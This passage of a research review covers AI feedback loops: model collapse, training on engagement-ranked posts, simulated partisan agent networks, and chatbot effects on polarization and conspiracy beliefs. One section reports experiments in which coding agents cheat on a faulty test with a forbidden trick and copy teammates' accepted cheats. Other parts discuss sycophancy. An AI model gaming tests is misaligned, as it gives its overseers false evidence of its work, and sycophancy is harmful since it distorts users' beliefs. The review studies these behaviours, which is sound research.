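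Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text does not replace the old web but joins it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, errors rose with every generation. When the new stories were an addition to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so strictly speaking the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

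They also proved the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. When each generation's data replace the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error. When the new data are added to the old, generation i adds only 1/i² as much, because the newest data make up a shrinking part of the total. After ten generations, the total added error is 10 times the first generation's if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times.

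Even with the old data kept, models in the same study that generated pictures of faces still lost details such as glasses. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in the research, some of which conflict. For example, when an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off, one team called this collapse, while another took it as evidence that keeping the old data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure, but they expect models to lose some rare content and can't say how much.

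*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the reply, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measures the loss of rare content. By the sixth generation, models trained only on synthetic text covered 4% as many rare words as at the start. With 30% fresh human text in each round, coverage stopped falling at 41% of its starting level. A pretrained model kept 59% of its coverage after ten generations of training on its own output, more than the 33% predicted from word frequencies alone. It seems to have drawn on what it had learned before the loop began.

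*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. It concludes that a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, as long as the models that generated the text drew on stable sources.

### Is frontier training exposed?

Leading developers cannot completely avoid AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained some in August 2026, although the best-connected sites had the least. Developers also deliberately generate training text, for example by having a model rephrase web pages or write textbooks. But they filter what they collect, and as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, they already hold large collections of human text from before ChatGPT. Their situation is therefore close to accumulation, in which AI text is added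 to human text rather than replacing it, and errors do not grow out of control.

Filters do let some machine-made text into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Nepenthes, a tool that feeds web crawlers a maze of machine-made nonsense. In the paper's reconstruction of the filtering for FineWeb, a large open collection of training text, about 3% of these pages got through. One of them contained a sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. A filter that checks whether text looks fluent cannot detect that it is meaningless or false.

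It is less clear whether a small amount of leakage does damage. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala and Namburi (2026) found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text in a small training test, and warned that developers who remove too much suspect text may also discard good text.

Training on AI output looks unlikely to make frontier models break down, but it could plausibly narrow their output gradually, and this would most affect views that few people write about. The effect on those views is an inference, because the experiments measured rare words and prediction errors, and none followed a minority opinion through several generations of models.

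### Training on posts that engagement ranking favors

Ranking algorithms can also influence models, because the short posts that draw the most reactions end up in training text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested the effect by continuing the pretraining of four small models on Twitter posts. "Junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no reactions at all. Each set came to about 1.2 million tokens, and all the models then received the same short post-training. Llama 3 8B had these scores, from 0 to 100:

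| Test | No Twitter posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The more junk the mixture contained, the worse the model did on the first two tests. Its most common failure on the science questions was to answer without reasoning first. The popularity of the posts had an effect separate from their length. On the science questions, the model scored 16.6 points lower after training on posts chosen only for popularity than after training on unpopular ones, and 10.0 points lower after training on posts chosen only for shortness than after training on long ones. Even after post-training on almost five times as many tokens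 as the junk set contained, the model remained about 17 points below its original science score.

The personality results are much weaker evidence. Training on the control posts, which were long and had no reactions, also raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7. A half-and-half mixture gave 29.4, less than the control posts alone. Training on tweets of any kind seems to affect this score.

The experiment also used a more extreme data mix than a large developer would, since the last part of the models' pretraining consisted only of tweets. When the researchers defined junk by its style and content, adding just 20% higher-quality posts brought the science score back to normal. They did not measure partisan hostility or belief in false claims, so "Brain rot" is evidence that selecting text for engagement can weaken a model's reasoning, not that the model takes on the quarrels in the posts.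 Developers could still use the result, because a filter based only on the writing would miss the harm associated with popularity.

### Simulated partisans form camps

In the third kind of loop, models influence one another through the messages they exchange, without being retrained. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a social network of 500 agents, each with a profile that included party, age, education and religion and was based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies. GPT-4o-mini decided what each agent posted and reposted, and whom it followed.

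The agents sorted themselves by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index:

E–I index = (follows across groups − follows within groups) ÷ all follows

The index is −1 if everyone follows only their own group and 0 if follows are evenly split. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

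Half of every ten-post feed consisted of popular posts by strangers, a simple form of engagement ranking, so Larooij and Törnberg are not quite right to describe these results as arising without recommendation algorithms. A variant that showed strangers' posts newest first is the better test, and the camps were just as separate there. Attention was more equal, with the most-followed agent having 56 followers instead of 203, but partisanship and influence were more closely linked. Showing agents more posts from the other party did little. Promoting posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning did the most to mix the camps, raising follows across groups from about 8% to 13%.

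Here the model reproduces human tribalism, because the researchers included a party in the profiles and GPT-4o-mini had learned from human text how partisans behave. It may even exaggerate that behavior, since a one-line political persona makes models far more hostile to outsiders than they are without one. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real behavior. The 92% describes how one model simulates Americans, which makes it plausible that real users would form camps under any ranking but does not establish it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives simulated users the more modest role of comparing possible changes to a platform before researchers test them on people.

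### A group bias that needs no human camps

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave agents a task with no partisan content. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each named a letter. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group. Whole groups still settled on a single letter out of ten, in most models within about 15 rounds per agent.

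Some letters won more often than others, even in models that showed no preference at the start. The researchers traced the cause in Llama 3.1 70B by limiting agents to two letters, Q and M. In the first round, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance. In the second round the figure was 48.7%, also no different from chance, because agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. In the third round, the share choosing M rose to 56.3%.

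The bias came from agents that had failed twice. Those that had tried M and then Q without a match went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents then met M more often, so M matched more often, and they kept using it.

Calling these agents "individually unbiased" is therefore only partly accurate. The model was biased all along, but the bias appeared only after a particular history, which a test of first choices never creates. Either way, a model can pass an audit that asks one question at a time and still push a group in one direction.

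Agents that always used the other letter could also overturn the one a group had settled on. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. In similar experiments with people, the share was about 25%.

The experiment introduced no human division, and it produced conformity rather than conflict. Separate groups could settle on different letters for no good reason, but the researchers did not test whether such groups would treat each other as outsiders. They suggest repeating the experiment with norms about gender or race, where biases from human text could combine with the group effect.

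### Cheating that spreads between neighbors

Agents in a group can also pass bad conduct to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated.

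Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing marked its work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents.

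Vaid considers two reasons why agents might copy an accepted cheat. They may treat its acceptance as permission, or they may copy it because it shows them a method that works, which would involve no social pressure. Both seem to contribute. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same, which points to permission. But most agents still copied the cheat, and many also copied cheats that nobody had approved, which points to the method.

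The spread of cheating had limits. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. On the first problem, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted, so the effect depends on how developers train a model.

These experiments also involved no political camp or human cheater. Vaid suggests that models may have learned from human text to follow a group. If so, they inherited the tendency to conform, but not the cheating itself. A false claim in a shared record might spread the same way, particularly if an automated check had approved it, but the experiments covered only programming.

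### Do models favor text written by AI?

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product or research paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the AI's version. A preference for other models' work would bring them closer to having a group loyalty, and the paper warns of discrimination against humans in general.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed data of this kind and found no detectable extra preference among models for their own text over another model's. A shared taste for a certain style is therefore probably a better explanation than "loyalty." People seem to have some of the same taste, since the UK writers described earlier usually preferred an AI paragraph to their own.

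A preference for AI-written text could matter even if it doesn't come from a bias toward other AIs as a group. Developers use models to grade answers and select training text, and chatbots choose which web pages to rely on. If all these systems prefer the style of AI writing, each round of selection would leave a little less human text for the next model to learn from.

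## Evidence that chatbots moderate opinions and inform people

Models that resemble one another can narrow what people read, but they can also give people who disagree the same facts. In 2026, several writers who blame social media for fragmentation argued that chatbots could therefore reverse some of it.

### The argument for convergence

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the general public, and that language models are moving it back. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling the models a "technocratising force." Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to his March 3 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion." According to Hvylya, the essay compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain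 them to citizens.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews writes that some media push people's views of reality apart, as the printing press did in 16th-century Europe. Others bring those views closer together, as American network television did in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three newscasts. Matthews groups chatbots with television because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. For example, X users asked Grok whether Renee Good, a driver whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis, had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

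Kotran adds an economic reason. Social media feeds earn money by holding attention, whereas chatbots answer users' questions, and AI companies build their models mainly for lawyers, bankers and other business customers who need accurate answers. In a 2026 Pew survey that Kotran cites, 42% of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information.

The audits described earlier support parts of this argument. Chatbots left foreign propaganda unchallenged less often than search engines did, and they almost never affirmed familiar falsehoods about elections. But the argument is also about how chatbots' answers affect the people who read them, which those audits did not examine.

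### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested the argument with 61 policy questions. He used language models to simulate users, some with political views based on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and some without. Every chatbot moved these users away from extreme positions. Burn-Murdoch classed Grok's influence as center-right and that of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as center-left.

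In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticized the way the test calculated changes of opinion. Nobody measured whether a user, real or simulated, had changed its mind. Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average instead:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose two users hold positions 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is a gap of 8. The formula gives these results:

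| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Their opinions afterward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: 5 to both | 1.8 and 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Extreme: 10 to both | 2.8 and 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Partly agrees with each: 3 and 7 | 1.4 and 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Fully agrees with each: 1 and 9 | 1 and 9 | 8 |
| More extreme than each: 0 and 10 | 0.8 and 9.2 | 8.4 |

In this formula, any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer brings users' opinions closer together, even if the answer is extreme. A chatbot that flatters both sides does too, unless it agrees with them completely. The gap grows only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users' own opinions. In the formula, agreement can never strengthen an opinion, but Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts and validation strengthened real people's opinions.

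Rosen-Birch also objects to the 20% weight, which Burn-Murdoch based on the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. That study measured the effect of chatbots instructed to persuade. This is a fair criticism of the size of the result but not its direction, since any weight between 0 and 1 would give the same pattern. The test shows that the chatbots' answers were usually more moderate than the views of the simulated people asking. It doesn't show whether real people would ask these questions, believe the answers, or become more set in their own views in response.

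### Ordinary chatbots and real opinions

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes close to testing the same prediction on people. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking with one of six popular models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Most participants discussed the proposals, for ten minutes on average, while a control group talked about travel. The models had only a minimal instruction to act as discussion partners.

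The researchers compared the results with four earlier "deliberative polls" on the same 65 proposals. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then retakes the survey.

| Change in | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion on each proposal | Moved | Tended to move in the same direction |
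| Spread of opinions on US political issues (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The spread of participants' opinions grew slightly, whereas it would have shrunk by a fifth if they had moved a fifth of the way toward a shared answer, as in Burn-Murdoch's formula. Because the growth was not significantly larger than in the control group, it is safer to conclude that the chatbots failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart. The chatbots still seem to have informed people in some sense, because average opinion tended to shift the way it does when citizens study an issue. Such a shift can happen without people converging, for instance if both parties become more favorable to geothermal energy but remain equally far apart.

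Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot contradicts people less than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. Their choice of topics also limits the result. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned rules for chatbots, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot narrowed differences, but mostly on practical decisions without a party line.

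Matthews assumes that a model treats everyone alike, which is nearly right for ChatGPT, according to a small audit at Princeton. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without being told whether memory was on. Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

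Some answers changed more than the average. ChatGPT gave a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy a neutral answer with memory off, but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. The results are preliminary, and they measure the effect of what ChatGPT infers from past conversations. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the shift can be much larger when users state their politics outright.

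### Political knowledge: chatbots compared with search

Chatbots might make people in both parties better informed even if they don't bring the parties closer together. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They had 1,147 people in the UK each research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Participants rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after their research.

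On the topics people researched, their belief in true statements rose and their belief in false ones fell. The improvement was almost identical for chatbots and search engines, close enough for the researchers to treat the two as equivalent. Chatbot users finished about 10% faster, in 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

Doing research also made people more favorable to progressive positions and less favorable to conservative ones. The shift was just as large among people who used a search engine as among those who used a chatbot, which suggests that left-leaning models didn't cause it.

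In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed the results. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found that an agreeable chatbot made attitudes more extreme. One possible reason for the difference is that Luettgau and colleagues asked participants to find out whether specific claims were true, which may have kept their attention on facts.

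The comparison with search matters for the convergence argument because it suggests that people who switch from a search engine to a chatbot will learn about as much as before. The larger benefit Kotran expects depends on people using chatbots in place of social media feeds, and the experiment had no group that scrolled a feed. The models are also old, and most lacked web access, while search pages now often include AI summaries.

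It is also unclear how many voters any effect would reach. Luettgau and colleagues estimate from a survey that in the week before the 2024 election, 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates that 8% to 40% of US adults use chatbots for election-related purposes, depending on the survey question's wording.

### Chatbots with instructions to moderate

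Chatbots can bring opinions closer together when a researcher gives them that goal. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes). They then talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. For the treatment group, Walter instructed GPT-4o to move participants to the midpoint, "keep the current level of support," and gave it fact-checked arguments for that position.

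Walter reports that this reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points. People ended up 0.39 points closer to the scale's midpoint than the control group did, where the largest possible distance from the midpoint is 3 points. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58. Most people did not change their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. The effect was still significant a month later, in a follow-up that Walter disguised as an unrelated survey.

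The control chatbot was instructed to make participants feel validated and leave more confident in their opinion, which could have inflated the difference between the control and treatment groups. But the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group, so most of the effect seems to come from the moderating chatbot.

A second experiment, with about 840 people, compared three ways of moderating opinion on immigration. Participants talked with the chatbot, talked with a person who held the opposing view and would earn $1 for changing their mind, or read the arguments. Walter found a reduction of roughly 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. When each group was analyzed separately, the change was significant for the chatbot and the text but not for the human persuaders, and it was largest for the text.

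This experiment had no untreated group, so its result is less certain than the first. Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so random differences between a person's two answers would tend to reduce the average distance from it. This problem doesn't affect the comparison among the three methods, which suggests that the arguments moderated people's opinions and that conversation added little, although people enjoyed the chatbot more.

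*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans that tested whether a chatbot's manner affects polarization. Two versions of the chatbot argued against the participant's most polarized view on a subject such as gun regulation. One was firm and direct, while the other was more receptive, acknowledging the participant's position and asking questions. A third version talked about something nonpolitical. Arguing against people made their views less extreme than the nonpolitical chat did. The receptive version also made them feel warmer toward people who disagreed with them and more willing to talk with them.

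A chatbot can sound receptive without agreeing with the user. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot politely contradicted users and made them more open to their opponents. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' chatbot, which took the user's side in quarrels, made people less willing to repair the relationship.

### Meeting the other side through a chatbot

The Ukraine experiment shifted opinions but did not make people feel warmer toward those who disagreed. In the immigration experiment, none of the three methods made participants share more money with someone who held the opposite view. A different kind of conversation seems to reduce affective polarization more effectively. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked with a chatbot that played a typical Republican, and Republicans talked with one that played a typical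 Democrat.

After talking with a chatbot about environmental policy for ten minutes, people in one study rated the other party 4.3 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer and judged its opinions more accurately. Those who learned more about its opinions also warmed to it more. In another study, participants could choose between a short conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death. Of those who had first talked with a chatbot about immigration for five minutes, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs.

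The chatbots achieved this with a distorted picture of both parties. The researchers gave them the same environmental survey as the participants, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Republican | Democratic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real partisans, average | 3.73 | 4.15 | 0.42 |
| Chatbots playing them | 3.08 | 4.58 | 1.49 |

By this measure, the model amplified the difference between the parties about 3.5 times. The conversations still corrected Democrats' beliefs about Republicans, because Democrats had imagined Republicans as even more opposed to green products than the chatbot was. Republicans had been nearly right about Democrats and learned less. A model can therefore exaggerate a division and still lead people to see it as smaller than they did before.

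In a study of Democrats, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations right after the conversation to an insignificant 0.05 a week later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that defied partisan expectations, such as a member of the other party who agreed with the participant, on 1,983 people. The conversations reduced hostility without changing policy views, but most of the effects had disappeared after a month.

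AI can also assist conversations between people. In a 2024 experiment in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a model draft statements that groups of people with different political opinions might accept, then revise them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups moved closer together. In another trial, a chat assistant suggested more respectful wording to people arguing online about gun regulation. The conversations improved, but The Decoder reports that political opinions stayed the same. This assistant only changed how people expressed their positions, whereas the model in the first experiment looked for a position they could share.

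### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024, *Science*) reported the first of the debunking experiments. In it, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

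*Science* has since attached a warning to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that problems with the public data set made some reported values hard to reproduce. The team posted correction data in September 2026, and the data set's description now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses. These problems cast doubt on the exact figures more than on the effect, because later experiments, including the 2026 ones described earlier, have found the effect again. However, some of the same researchers ran the later studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

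*Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of the method are necessary. Debunking worked about as well when the chatbot disclosed that it meant to persuade, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It also worked when the chatbot was told to inform people rather than persuade them, which is closer to what an ordinary chatbot does. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or evidence reduced the effect substantially. The single-message result agrees with Walter's finding that a page of arguments worked as well as a conversation. Together, the results suggest that a chatbot's main advantage is its ability to find the facts that answer a person's particular reasons.

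*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that debunking reduced belief even right after an event, when that advantage should be smaller because few reliable facts exist. But people who had discussed theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk were just as likely as others to suspect a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories fell by 3.3 points, but the drop was barely significant, and it was not significant after adjusting for who had returned for the follow-up.

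Across these trials, beliefs about facts and policies generally lasted longer than feelings toward opponents. The effects on conspiracy beliefs and on support for Ukraine were still present after one or two months, while most of the warmth toward the other party faded within a week. *Beyond argumentation* is an exception. It found that an AI that questioned people about their reasoning moderated their political views, most of all on abortion, but results were mixed on whether the change lasted a month.

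### Who asks, who trusts the answer, and who pays

In nearly all of these trials, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside an experiment, people who believe a conspiracy theory may never ask a chatbot to examine it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even as AI use spreads, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. That would limit AI's helpful effects as well as its harmful ones.

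People may also reject a chatbot they consider hostile to their side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the experiment described earlier, found that ChatGPT's corrections of economic misconceptions worked less well on people who had read that its training data favored the other party. As chatbots become a subject of partisan argument, they may therefore lose influence over the people who disagree with them most.

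It is uncertain whether people with extreme views are the hardest to reach. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of 336 people, suggests that they may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. But in the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, the little warmth that remained after a week was concentrated among the most extreme partisans.

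The economic argument depends on who pays for the chatbot. Business customers have reason to pay for accuracy, but a company that funded a free chatbot through advertising would earn more the longer people used it, the same incentive that shapes social media feeds. Users may not resist a chatbot designed to keep them talking. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their values. In Walter's first experiment, people enjoyed and trusted the moderating chatbot less than the one that validated them.

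There is some pressure on companies to make chatbots less sycophantic. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which AI was nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. But the respondents wanted more challenge and correction. Matthews calls sycophancy the strongest reason to doubt the convergence argument, but expects the threat of large legal damages to push companies away from sycophancy.

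Even if chatbots bring people together, the shared view could be wrong. The midpoint in Walter's first experiment was the existing level of aid to Ukraine, which isn't necessarily the best policy. Models also share political leanings. The Decoder reports that in the *Washington Post*'s test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than the other models but still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones, probably because it learned from the same data as the others or from their output. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) warns Danish voters against asking chatbots for advice, because popular ones tend to favor certain parties.

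Matthews's own example of a unifying medium had this fault. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, the activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in Alabama. Viewers then could at least know that three networks with similar habits chose their news. But someone who compares two chatbots' answers may take their agreement as independent confirmation when both models learned the same mistake from the same text.
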